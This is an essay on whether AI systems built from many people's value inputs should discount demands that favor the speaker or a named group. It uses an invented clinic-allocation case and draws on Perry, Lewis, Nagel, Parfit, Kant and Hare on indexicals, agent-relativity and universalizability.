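# Self-favoring and group-favoring demands in AI systems that weigh many people's values

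## What people ask of a shared AI system, and what it would mean to discount a request

Developers of AI systems have begun to ask large numbers of people how those systems should behave, and to build the answers into a single model that everyone uses. Many of the answers concern all users alike, such as requests to be truthful or polite. Some people, though, ask the system to favor them or a group they name. Moral philosophers have long tested such requests by asking whether the speaker could accept the same rule with the roles exchanged. A request that passes is universalizable, meaning roughly that the speaker can state it without names or words like "my" and stand by it in every similar case. People disagree about whether a system that weighs many people's values should give less weight to the requests that fail.

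People give input to an AI system in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, annotators compare pairs of responses and developers pool the comparisons to train the model (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). Developers also run surveys. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses, and the company used the results to revise the document that sets out how its models should behave. People can also write the rules themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had 1,002 US adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the ones with broad support. A value input is anything a person supplies to shape a system's behavior, whether a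 vote, a ranking, a rating or a written statement.

One person's input to a shared AI system matters to the others because the same set of behaviors applies to many people with competing interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that when participants vote on principles, the majority's choices govern the model in all cases, including for users who disagreed. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) contrasts a system that serves only its operator with one that serves society, which must also count the costs and benefits that fall on everyone else. A request can be harmless in one kind of system and contentious in the other. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read instructions that 1,500 people wrote to a language model in their own words, and found one person who wanted responses that matched their religious viewpoints. This takes nothing from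 anybody as a setting on that person's own assistant, but as the default for every user it would give one faith's answers to people of other faiths and of none.

### Interests and demands

An interest is what makes a person's life go better or worse, or what the person wants for their own life. A demand is a statement of how the system should treat people. "I need a clinic appointment" reports an interest, while "patients like me go first" is a demand. The same person may say both, but they call for different responses. A nurse can check whether the patient needs an appointment, but examining the patient can't settle whether to adopt the demand, because it is a proposal for ranking people.

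The distinction also separates lying from favoritism. A resident who exaggerates her pain misreports an interest. Economists have studied this problem closely, and Wojtowicz and colleagues look for "strategyproof" training procedures, in which nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want. But a resident who sincerely wants her neighborhood served first isn't misreporting anything, so a strategyproof procedure would record her demand accurately, and the designer would still have to decide what to do with it.

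The closest match in the alignment literature to the distinction between interests and demands is in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). It distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern only the person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which also take in moral and social considerations. Both differ from elicited preferences, which are whatever a given method collects. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are decent evidence about their welfare but poor evidence about whether they think, all things considered, that the model should do it. Interests correspond fairly well to welfare preferences. Demands correspond less well to all-things-considered preferences, since a person can demand first place in a queue without having considered anyone else.

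One philosophical reason not to count everything a person wants as part of that person's interest is that doing so leaves no room for clear-headed self-sacrifice. The philosopher David Sobel criticizes accounts of well-being that tie preferences stemming from patriotism, team spirit or morality as closely to a person's own good as narrowly self-serving ones. On such accounts, a man who gives up his appointment because a neighbor is in worse pain has sacrificed nothing, because his wish to do so is just another of his interests.

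In practice, AI developers often fail to separate personal preferences from views of the public good. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" in their place. The format of the data also contributes because, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note, a choice between two responses does not let people separate a personal preference from a view of the public good. Someone may choose one appointment schedule over another because it gets her seen on Tuesday or because she thinks it is fair, but the recorded choice is the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its survey gathered individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily bringing in wider social factors. Designers can ask about the two separately. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and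 colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, had people compare sets of principles once for personal use and once for governing AI in general.

Discounting an input means giving it less than its ordinary weight, or none at all. The debate is about discounting demands. Discounting an interest would mean treating one person's pain as smaller than another's equal pain, which is already a form of the favoritism in dispute. Discounting a demand does not change how much the speaker's needs count. It should also not change how much any facts offered with the demand count, because people often give reasons for their demands, and those reasons can be sound even when the demand is excessive.

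### A clinic for Hill and Valley

A small invented case will serve to compare the arguments. A town has 100 people, 60 in a neighborhood called Hill and 40 in one called Valley. One AI system assigns the clinic's appointments. There are ten a week, and in each neighborhood more than ten people want one. The town invites residents to say how the system should decide, and it receives five demands:

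- "Put me first."
- "Put Hill first."
- "Put each person's own group first."
- "Put those in most pain first."
- "Put Valley first, because its clinic was closed to pay for Hill's."

"Put me first" refers to whoever says it, so if all 100 residents say it, the system has 100 incompatible instructions in identical words. "Put Hill first" is the same instruction whoever gives it, and since more than ten Hill residents want appointments, following it leaves Valley with none. "Put each person's own group first" names nobody and sounds even-handed, but it means putting Hill first for Hill's residents and Valley first for Valley's, which is impossible in a single queue.

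"Put those in most pain first" ranks patients by facts about them, so the person asking for it may end up at the back of the queue. The rule is still open to dispute. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI and fairness, uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, a patient in moderate pain might get a smaller chance of an appointment, whereas a strict pain ranking might give them none. The demand about Valley's closed clinic names a group, as "put Hill first" does, but it comes with a reason that anyone can look into.

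Researchers have studied similar questions in real allocation problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested ways of combining people's preferences, using data about who should receive a kidney and where a charity should send food.

### Four ways to treat a demand

The designer of the clinic system can exclude a demand, lower its weight, restate it in general terms, or count it in full and let opposing demands offset it. A simple formula shows how these differ. Suppose the system scores each possible schedule $x$ by adding up what residents have supplied:

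$$S(x) = \sum_i \big[\, I_i(x) + d_i\, D_i(x) \,\big]$$

Here $I_i(x)$ is how well the schedule serves resident $i$'s interest, $D_i(x)$ is how well it satisfies that resident's demand, and $d_i$ is a number from 0 to 1. Exclusion sets $d_i$ to 0, full counting sets it to 1, and a partial discount sets it in between. Restating leaves $d_i$ unchanged and replaces $D_i$. The formula depends on keeping interest and demand separate, because standard models of aggregation attach one weight to each person's preferences as a whole. Lowering that weight for a resident who said "put Hill first" would reduce the weight on her need for a doctor as well as on her demand.

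**Exclusion** means that the system ignores the demand but still counts the speaker's interest. Philosophers have defended this for extreme cases. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) observes that some preferences are so perverse that they forfeit any right to respect, and that a theory based only on amounts of satisfaction cannot distinguish a starving person's meal from a sadist's indulgence. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) would leave racist and malicious preferences out of the social sum. "Put me first" is hardly malicious, so excluding it requires a different criterion. One candidate is that the demand fails a role swap. Developers already exclude inputs on more ordinary grounds. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rate and add to criteria for chatbot answers. From the resulting dataset, *CoVal*, they removed entries that were unclear,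 self-contradictory, irrelevant or written in disregard of the instructions. They do not list favoring oneself as a ground for removal.

One way to discount a demand is to give it **lower weight**. Suppose each resident backs one demand, and the demand with the most total weight sets the order. 45 people back "put Hill first", 25 back "put Valley first" and 30 back "put those in most pain first". At full weight, Hill wins. If the designer halves the weight of the demands that name a neighborhood, the totals become 22.5, 12.5 and 30, and the pain rule wins. Any factor below two thirds has the same effect. But a discount that applies equally to both neighborhoods can't change the order between them, so if nobody had backed the pain rule, Hill would win at every weight above zero. A designer therefore has to know what the other demands are to predict the effect of a partial discount. Weights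 of some kind are routine. One of the scoring rules in *CoVal* multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average rating.

In **restatement**, the designer looks for a general principle behind the demand and counts that instead. Bell and colleagues use a language model to rephrase people's statements as generally applicable principles. One participant had asked an AI to remember past conversations and learn "what I like and don't like"; the model produced the principle that AI should remember past conversations and learn user preferences. Little seems lost by removing the "I". The clinic request is harder to restate. If the resident who said "put me first" is in agony, "put those in most pain first" may capture her meaning. If she is only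 in a hurry, the nearest general rule might be "put people with urgent jobs first", which would produce a different queue, so whoever rephrases her request is making policy, even if they don't intend to.

Under **full counting**, the designer relies on opposing demands to cancel. This works well enough for "put me first". If all 100 residents say it with equal force, each demand favors a different person, so interests settle the order. Group demands cancel only when the groups are the same size. If everyone in town backs their own neighborhood, a majority vote gives Hill all ten appointments, one for every six of its residents, and Valley none.

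A lottery does better. Suppose the system draws one resident at random each week and follows that person's demand. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this method, which is usually called random dictatorship. Hill then comes first in 60 percent of weeks and Valley in 40 percent, which gives every resident an average chance of 10 percent. This result is equal, but it takes no account of who is ill, and it depends on everyone asking for their own neighborhood to come first. If half of Valley's residents ask for "most pain first" instead, and pain is equally common in both neighborhoods, the average weekly chance falls to 7 percent in Valley and rises to 12 percent in Hill, because fewer Valley residents are asking for Valley to come first.

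The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a harsher version of this problem, in which a majority is so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. He pointed out that a sum of satisfactions could favor removing the minority. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that no real bigots have desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering involved. Chang answers that the desires need not be unrealistically intense, because with enough bigots or few enough victims, the sum will still favor removal. Chang is right, at least about any method that simply adds satisfactions.

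Some designers prefer to record disagreements rather than resolve them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision in an AI's written principles as settled, contested or underdetermined, and the fuller version of *CoVal* keeps criteria that contradict one another. This suits a chatbot that can present several views. An appointment system can also record the dispute, but it still has to decide who gets each appointment.

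### The question and the main answers

People disagree about whether a demand should count for less when the speaker could not accept the same rule with the roles exchanged. One view, with roots in Kant, is that it should, because a rule that its own author would reject from the other side gives nobody else a reason to follow it. Another, which draws on the economist John Harsanyi, is to count everyone's interests equally and set aside the extra weight people want for themselves or their group. Defenders of partiality hold that people may properly favor their families, neighbors or communities, so some demands deserve their full weight even if they fail the test. Others say it depends on whether the system serves one person or a whole town. Still others would leave the demands as they are and rely on the voting procedure to limit what any one group can take.

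## Indexical, agent-relative and non-universalizable demands told apart

People often confuse three properties that a demand can have. A demand is indexical if it contains a word, such as "I" or "my", whose reference depends on who is speaking. It is agent-relative if it gives each person an aim that refers back to that person. It can also fail to be universalizable. Each property can occur without the other two, so an argument for discounting demands that have one of them may not apply to demands that have another. Indexical words are also an unreliable guide to whether a demand is self-favoring. A designer who searched public input for "me" and "my" would find "put me first" but miss "put Hill first" when Hill writes it, and would also catch a resident who writes "put me behind anyone in worse pain than I am".

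### Indexical demands

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went around the counter. Finally he realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behavior changed only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no substitute for "I" explains the change. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A description like "the only bearded philosopher in the store" has the same problem, and it might not fit him, since he could have forgotten that he had shaved. Perry solves this by separating the state a believer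 is in from what that person believes. All shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads them to check their own carts, but each has a belief about a different person.

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, explains that the philosopher David Kaplan drew a similar distinction for sentences. Kaplan calls the fixed meaning of an indexical its character. A character is a function that takes the context in which someone speaks and returns a content, and for "I" or "me" that content is always the speaker. "Put me first" therefore has one character but a different content for each resident. Ana from Hill uses it to ask that Ana go first, and Ben from Valley uses it to ask that Ben go first. If a developer strips the names from written comments before processing them, "put me first" becomes useless, but "put Hill first" keeps its meaning.

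David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, makes the related point that beliefs and desires about oneself concern properties, which a person ascribes to himself or wants to have. Philosophers had usually treated a desire as a desire that the world be a certain way. Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Each god lacks knowledge of his own properties, such as whether he lives on the tallest mountain, even though he knows everything about what the world is like.

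His example for desire is a man with amnesia who is lost in a library. In some possible worlds, one lost reader gets out and another doesn't, and for all the man knows, he could be either. He wants to be the one who gets out, but he neither likes nor dislikes such a world as a whole. Similarly, a clinic schedule always puts someone first, so wanting to be first does not rank one schedule above another until we specify who wants it. In the scoring formula for the clinic, $D_i(x)$ for "put me first" is 1 if resident $i$ comes first in schedule $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the same words give a different function for each resident.

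An indexical demand need not be selfish. "Put me behind anyone in worse pain than I am" contains two indexicals, and Ana can remove both by saying that everyone should wait behind anyone in worse pain. The rule is then universalizable, and it gives everyone the same aim. "Put Ana first" contains no indexical, but if Ana writes it, the system will produce the same schedule as if she had written "put me first". A filter that discounted requests containing first-person words would therefore penalize Ana's considerate request and favor people who used their own names.

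### Whether indexicals are essential

Some philosophers think Perry and Lewis made too much of these cases. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue against the claim that every complete explanation of an action must include a first-person thought. If François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet, the usual explanation includes thoughts like "I am François" and "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever think it is enough that François believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes ducking will prevent it. They also describe a robot, Robbie, whose map of its surroundings labels Robbie "R", as one object among many, and has no special marker for "me". To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to the object labeled "R" and closes the distance.

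*The Inessential Indexical* makes a separate objection to Perry's supermarket story. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book argues that Perry's cases show only that replacing an indexical with another term can spoil an explanation, and that the same is true of ordinary names. In its version of the story, a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, keeps passing Superman, and changes course on learning that they are the same man.

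Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, accepts this objection but thinks another of Perry's cases does reveal something special about the first person. A bear is chasing Al while Betty watches. Both want the bear to leave and believe that it will if Al rolls up in a ball. Only Al has a motive to roll up in a ball, although Betty knows exactly who Al is. Ninan argues that this is a problem for the traditional view, on which anything a person can believe is true or false for everyone alike. One repair, close to Lewis's view, allows the content of a first-person belief, such as Al's "if I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", to be true for one person and false for another. Ninan thinks this repair would plausibly solve the problem but doesn't claim that the resulting theory is true. Replying to an earlier version of this argument, Cappelen and Dever say they never claimed that people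 with the same beliefs and desires would perform the same type of action.

Ninan has the better case about ordinary human psychology. Cappelen and Dever's examples show that some possible agent could act without first-person thoughts, but not how often people do, and they call their own view on that an armchair suspicion. The classification of demands does not depend on who is right. If Cappelen and Dever are right, Ana's wish to be first is a wish that Ana be first, and her demand favors a named person. If Lewis is right, her wish includes something that no list of facts about the town would capture, but the clinic system doesn't need it. Like Robbie, the system can work from a list of labeled residents, and on either view its instruction is "Ana first". The argument requires only the weaker point that "me" refers to different people when different people say it, and the reviewer notes that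 Cappelen and Dever regard indexicality as real enough.

### Agent-relative demands

Indexicality is a property of words, while agent-relativity is a property of the aims that a rule gives people. The terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. Thomas Nagel had already drawn the distinction in 1970 under other names. His formal test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, is to write out the general principle behind a reason and check whether its condition refers back to the person who has the reason.

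Suppose someone has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Two principles could lie behind it, where $p$ stands for any person and $A$ for any act:

$$\forall p\,\forall A:\ \text{if } A \text{ will make someone happy, then } p \text{ has reason to promote } A$$

$$\forall p\,\forall A:\ \text{if } A \text{ will make } p\text{'s friend happy, then } p \text{ has reason to promote } A$$

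The first principle gives an agent-neutral reason, since a call that pleased a stranger equally would be just as worthwhile. The second gives an agent-relative reason, because its condition refers to $p$. By this test utilitarianism is agent-neutral and egoism is agent-relative. Under utilitarianism everyone should promote welfare no matter whose it is, while under egoism each person should promote their own. A reference to $p$ doesn't count if it only says that the act is possible for $p$. Every reason includes that reference, so counting it would make all reasons agent-relative.

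Philip Pettit proposed a different test, under which a reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it must include a pronoun referring back to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test depends on a contested view about indexicals. Suppose that reasons are facts and that no facts are specially first-personal. Then "this would please me", said by Ana, states the same fact as "this would please Ana", so a full statement never requires the pronoun and no reason counts as agent-relative. Nagel's test is the safer choice here because $p$ is a variable ranging over everyone and does not change its meaning with the speaker, so the test works whether or not Cappelen and Dever are right.

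Philosophers also disagree about what the distinction applies to. According to *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, Nagel applies it to values, reasons and principles, Parfit to theories, and others to rules or predicates. A demand made to an AI system is not quite any of these. A workable approach is to ask what aims people would have if they all accepted the demand. If everyone in town accepted "put Hill first", all 100 would want Hill's patients seen first, including Valley's residents. If everyone accepted "put each person's own group first", 60 would want Hill first and 40 would want Valley first. The first demand gives everyone the same aim, so it is agent-neutral even though it names a group. The second names no group but is agent-relative, because each person's aim depends on which group they belong to.

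### Universalizable demands

In its minimal logical form, universalizability makes two requirements. The rule must contain no indexicals and no names of particular people, groups or places, and whoever proposes it must apply it to every case that is alike in the relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ban on names "generality" and the requirement to treat like cases alike "universality", which it describes as uncontroversial and perhaps trivial.

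The requirement to treat like cases alike does not by itself rule out "put Hill first". A Hill resident can consistently say that anyone who lives in Hill goes first, including Ben if he moved there. If living in Hill counts as a relevant respect, she is treating like cases alike, so the bar on names is needed to exclude her demand.

A role swap can test for both parts, provided that the right things change places. Let $s$ describe everyone's circumstances, let $R(s)$ be the queue that a rule produces, and let $\sigma$ be a swap of two parties. The rule has the right form if

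$$R(\sigma s) = \sigma R(s)$$

A rule passes the test if swapping the two parties' circumstances swaps their places in the queue and changes nothing else. Suppose Ana's pain is 3 out of 10 and Ben's is 8. "Put those in most pain first" places Ben ahead, and if their pain levels are swapped, it places Ana ahead, so it passes. "Put Ana first" fails because it places Ana ahead both times.

"Put Hill first" is harder to test. If Ana and Ben exchange all their circumstances, including their addresses, Ben takes Ana's place in the queue, and the rule seems to pass. It fails only when the two neighborhoods exchange all their characteristics, including size, illnesses and history, because Hill still comes first. The test therefore has to swap whatever the demand names, whether that is a person, a neighborhood or a country.

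Passing the test shows only that a rule has the right form. Ana might propose the pain rule while she is in agony and reject it once she recovers. The test doesn't settle whether she could accept the rule from both positions, a question Kant, Hare and Rawls each answer differently. A rule with a rigged description can also pass, such as "put the neighborhood with the water tower first" in a town whose only water tower is in Hill.

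A rule can be universal in form without being impartial. For example, the egoist principle that each person should do whatever is best for themselves is universal but agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people often confuse universality with agent-neutrality, and that attempts to derive one from the other, including Hare's, have encouraged the mistake.

### The five clinic demands

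The table applies the three distinctions to the clinic demands. Its last column shows whether one system with one queue could follow each demand.

| Demand | Contains an indexical? | Aim for those who accept it | Universalizable in form? | Can one system follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put me first" | Yes | Same for all, if they accept what Ana is asking for | No, it depends on who is speaking | Yes, if it knows the speaker and only one person asks |
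| "Put Hill first" | No | Same for all | No, it names Hill | Yes |
| "Put each person's own group first" | No | Different for Hill and Valley | Yes | No |
| "Put those in most pain first" | No | Same for all | Yes | Yes |
| "Put Valley first, because its clinic was closed to pay for Hill's" | No | Same for all | Not as worded, though the reason may be | Yes |

"Put Hill first" has the same structure as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle that God's commanding an act is a reason to do it. That principle contains a name, "God", but gives everyone the same reason, so it is agent-neutral. These cases show that agent-neutrality requires much less than fairness, though the two can sound alike. A rule that gave everyone the aim of enriching one particular family would also be agent-neutral.

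The entry for "put me first" depends on what accepting it means. If the other residents accept what Ana is asking for, they all want Ana to go first, but if they adopt her words, each wants to go first, and the aim becomes agent-relative. The difference matters because Ana might defend her demand with the universal principle that all people should seek first place for themselves. That principle gives both Ana and Ben a reason to ask, but it gives the clinic system no reason to agree with either. Parfit describes an agent-relative reason as one that may not be a reason for anyone else. Ana therefore needs a further premise about why the system should act on her reasons.

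The demand for Valley fails the role swap if the system considers only its first three words. But the reason attached to it suggests a rule that names no neighborhood, such as giving priority to any neighborhood that lost its clinic to pay for another neighborhood's. That rule passes because it would favor Hill if the histories were reversed.

### A universal rule that one system cannot follow

"Put each person's own group first" has no indexical, because "own" refers back to "each person", not to the speaker. A Valley resident can sincerely accept it with the roles reversed, since she already agrees that Hill's residents should favor Hill. It is a clear rule for 100 people who are each deciding whom to help.

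This rule causes trouble when someone gives it to a single system. Nagel's formula refers to the agent, which is now the clinic system, and that system lives in neither neighborhood and has no group of its own. If the system instead applies the rule on behalf of every resident, it gets 60 instructions to rank Hill above Valley and 40 to rank Valley above Hill. The pain rule doesn't have this problem, because all 100 residents who apply it to the same facts arrive at the same queue.

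A designer could try to rescue the rule by counting how many residents see their own group come first, which amounts to a majority vote that Hill wins. But this replaces the rule with "put the largest group first", which is agent-neutral and which a Valley resident who accepted the original has no reason to accept. The designer could instead reserve six of the ten weekly appointments for Hill and four for Valley. Many residents might find that fair, but it is a rule about proportional shares, and neither group comes first overall.

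The system could also favor the group of whichever resident is using it. If a Hill resident logged on, it would move Hill's patients up, and if a Valley resident then logged on, it would move them back down, so the final order would depend on who logged on last.

Rules of this kind work well when one person's result takes nothing from another's. The principle that Bell and colleagues' model wrote, that AI should learn user preferences, is also universal and gives each user a different result. A chatbot can follow it for everyone at once, because remembering Ana's tastes doesn't affect Ben's. In a single queue, however, moving one person forward moves someone else back.

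The reason for not acting on "put each person's own group first" is different from the reason for resisting "put Hill first". A discount on demands that fail a role swap would lower the weight of "put Hill first" and leave "put each person's own group first" at full weight, but that weight has no effect because the demand doesn't rank the schedules. To use it in the scoring formula, the designer has to supply a $D_i(x)$ that the resident never stated. If the designer bases it on the resident's own neighborhood, a universal principle turns into "put my group first", and the system may then discount her for a demand she didn't make. It would be better to ask her what she wants a shared system to do when the groups' claims conflict.

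## Universalizability tests in Kant, Hare and Rawls

Ana's pain rule can have the right form even if she would drop it after she recovers, so philosophers have also looked for ways to test whether people really accept the rules they propose. Immanuel Kant looked for a contradiction in what the person wills. R. M. Hare asked the person to imagine losing under the rule, and John Rawls asked what people would choose if they did not know who they were. A demand can pass one of these tests and fail another.

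### Kant's search for a contradiction

Kant's formula of universal law tells people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as laws for everyone. A maxim is a person's own principle of action. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives it the form "I will do this action for this purpose" and divides the test into steps. The person states the maxim, imagines a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts on it, and checks whether acting on it in that world would involve a contradiction, regardless of whether they would like living there.

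In Kant's best-known example, someone who needs money promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the promise would not produce the money. Philosophers disagree about where the contradiction lies. On one reading, the practice of promising would disappear, so the act would become inconceivable. On another, the universal law conflicts with purposes that rational beings naturally have, such as happiness. Olson prefers a third, the practical reading of Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, on which the act would no longer be an effective way to achieve its purpose. This reading handles murder better, because murder remains conceivable however many people commit it. A job candidate who kills a rival to get a post could not feel secure if every candidate did the same.

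Kantians call these contradictions in conception. A contradiction in the will arises when the universal law conflicts with something a person has to will in order to will anything at all. Someone who resolves never to help others, to have more leisure, can imagine a world where nobody helps anyone. But everybody needs help to survive infancy and illness, so nobody can consistently will that world. Contradictions in conception produce strict duties, such as never making false promises, while contradictions in the will produce looser ones, such as helping some people some of the time.

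A maxim has to state what a person is doing and why, which Ana's demand leaves out. Suppose her maxim is "I will tell the system to serve me first, in order to see the doctor first." If everyone with that purpose does the same, her instruction gets her nothing. On the practical reading, this is a contradiction in conception, because her demand, like the false promise, works only while other people don't do the same.

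Harmless maxims can also fail this way. A resident who arrives at seven in the morning to avoid the crowd would meet a crowd if everyone with that purpose arrived at seven, but nobody thinks she has wronged the others. The practical reading rules out plans that depend on other people not following them, whether or not those plans are unfair.

The test has a worse fault when applied to "Put Hill first." A Hill resident's maxim might be "I will tell the system to put my neighborhood first, so that my neighbors get appointments." If everyone in town tells the system to favor their own neighborhood and it follows the majority, Hill still gets all ten appointments, so her maxim involves no contradiction in conception. The same maxim stops working for a Valley resident, whose neighborhood is in the minority. A designer who used this test to discount demands would therefore discount only the minority's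 favoritism.

Kantians can object to the majority's demand in two ways. One is to point to a contradiction in the will. A Hill resident may someday fall ill in a town where she is in the minority, so she can't consistently will that every majority keep all the care for itself. This argument is weaker against someone who is sure she will never leave Hill, although few people can be sure of that.

The other is Kant's formula of humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant applied it to the false promise by pointing out that the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing. Under "put Hill first", the needs of Valley's patients have no effect on the schedule, however sick they are, and the size of the majority does not change that. The formula therefore draws attention to the person who loses, which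 the practical reading does not. It also explains why the pain rule is different, since a patient with a sore knee who waits behind someone in agony has had his pain compared with hers on equal terms. Its drawback is that someone has to judge what treating a person as an end requires. Olson formalized the universal law version partly because it leaves less to such judgment.

### Hare's creditor

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to get a similar result from the meaning of the word "ought". LeMasters describes Hare's main example in *Hare on Universalizability*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B is inclined to say, "I ought to put A in prison, because he will not pay me."

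On Hare's account, "ought" is universal, so B is committed to the same judgment about anyone in his position. C is in that position, so B must accept that C ought to put him in prison. "Ought" is also prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely accepts an "ought" judgment accepts the instruction that goes with it. B would have to accept "let C put me in prison", and he doesn't. He must therefore withdraw his claim that he ought to imprison A. He can still imprison A, but he has lost his moral justification for doing so.

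The argument works even if C is imaginary, so it doesn't depend on B being afraid of C. B only has to consider a case exactly like this one in which he is the debtor. Hare asks what B says now about that case, not what B *would* say if he were the debtor, because B could reply to the second question that a debtor's opinion is no concern of his.

At the clinic, Ana's pain is 3 out of 10 and Ben's is 8. If she says the system ought to put her first, she has to name a feature of her case that justifies this, and being Ana doesn't count. If she names living in Hill, she must accept that Ben goes first when he lives in Hill and she lives in Valley with a pain of 8. Most people in her place would stop claiming that the system ought to put them first. We can use the same test to check whether she means the pain rule she proposed when she was in agony, since she must also accept it for the case in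 which she has recovered and Ben has not.

Ana gains little by describing herself in detail in her rule. *Hare's Error* quotes Hare's distinction between a universal rule, which contains no names, and a general one, which is unspecific. A ban on all killing is more general than a ban with exceptions for self-defense, adultery and court-ordered executions, but the two are equally universal. Ana may therefore make her rule as specific as she likes, even with a rigged description that fits only her, but she must then accept it in an imagined case where Ben fits the description and she does not.

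B has several ways out. He can use "ought" without meaning it universally, or without accepting the instruction, but Hare replies that either way he is no longer making a moral judgment. He can point to a difference between his case and A's, but it must be one he would still count if A had it. Or he can decline to make any moral judgment at all. Ana can do that too, by saying she has no view about what ought to happen and simply wants to go first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes that Hare always allowed this option. It is the important one for someone designing a shared system, because much public input expresses a wish and makes no claim about what is right.

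Critics have also doubted that moral judgments must be universal. Alasdair MacIntyre, whose objections LeMasters reviews, imagined a pacifist who says, "I ought to abstain from war, but I cannot condemn those who fight." This may well be a moral judgment about one person alone, but a demand for a place in a single queue can't be, because it also determines where everyone else stands.

Don Locke's objection is more serious. He imagines a man named Nimrod Q. Poindexter who holds that people with that name ought to rule. Nimrod has given a reason, and anyone who calls his name irrelevant is using a moral standard, though Hare promised a test that used only logic. LeMasters replies that Hare never tried to say which reasons are good, and only asked people whether they would accept their own rule when it went against them. That is a fair account of Hare, but Locke's objection still applies to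 anyone who wants to use the test on public input. A designer who rejects "put Hill first" because an address has nothing to do with medical need must already hold a view about what matters in a clinic.

Locke also doubted that people can always imagine trading places. His example was a white South African under apartheid, asked to imagine being a black South African with a wholly different background. LeMasters answers that Hare requires only an honest attempt. Hill and Valley are similar enough for such an attempt. Where groups differ in religion or in what they have suffered, a person's report that they have imagined swapping roles and still accept the rule deserves less trust.

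### The fanatic

Some people pass Hare's test with a rule that almost everyone else finds appalling. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) distinguishes interests from ideals and calls someone who overrides other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal a fanatic. His main example is a fascist. A fanatical creditor would believe that debtors belong in prison even if he were the debtor.

The clinic could have one as well. Carl lives in Hill, as do all the descendants of the town's founders, and he believes those descendants deserve to come first. When asked what should happen if he were sick and had no such ancestors, he says he should wait. If he is sincere, he passes the test. Hare expected most people like Carl to change their minds once they vividly imagined being in the other position, but he accepted that some would not.

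Carl's neighbor also wants Hill first, but she admits she would object if she lived in Valley. A discount based on Hare's original test would remove her demand but leave Carl's identical one at full weight, so the system would penalize candor and give zealots more influence.

Hare tried to close this gap in a later essay, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He argues that Carl must set aside all his own desires, including his ideals, as the author of the judgment, but may count them as one of the people it affects. They then count for no more than anyone else's equally strong desires. Carl has to ask what he would wish for in each person's position, with that person's desires instead of his own. Hare concludes that Carl will choose whatever satisfies people's desires most overall, which is a form of utilitarianism.

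Carl's ideal is now one desire among those of 100 people, and it prevails only if it is strong enough to outweigh all the desires it would frustrate. Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around really were more intense than all the suffering involved, the Nazi's desire should prevail under his theory. He again answers that no real bigot wants anything so strongly, and adds that ordinary moral intuitions developed to deal with ordinary cases and are no guide to far-fetched ones.

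The reply works against Carl alone but not against a large number of people with mild versions of his wish, which is the difficulty Chang raised about Hare's answer to Williams. To take a realistic case, suppose each of Hill's 60 residents has a wish worth one unit that Hill should come first, and each of Valley's 40 has an equally mild wish that it should not. The balance is 20 units in Hill's favor, so ranking by pain wins only if it relieves more than 20 units of extra suffering. If it would relieve 15, the preferences of people who may not even want an appointment decide who sees the doctor.

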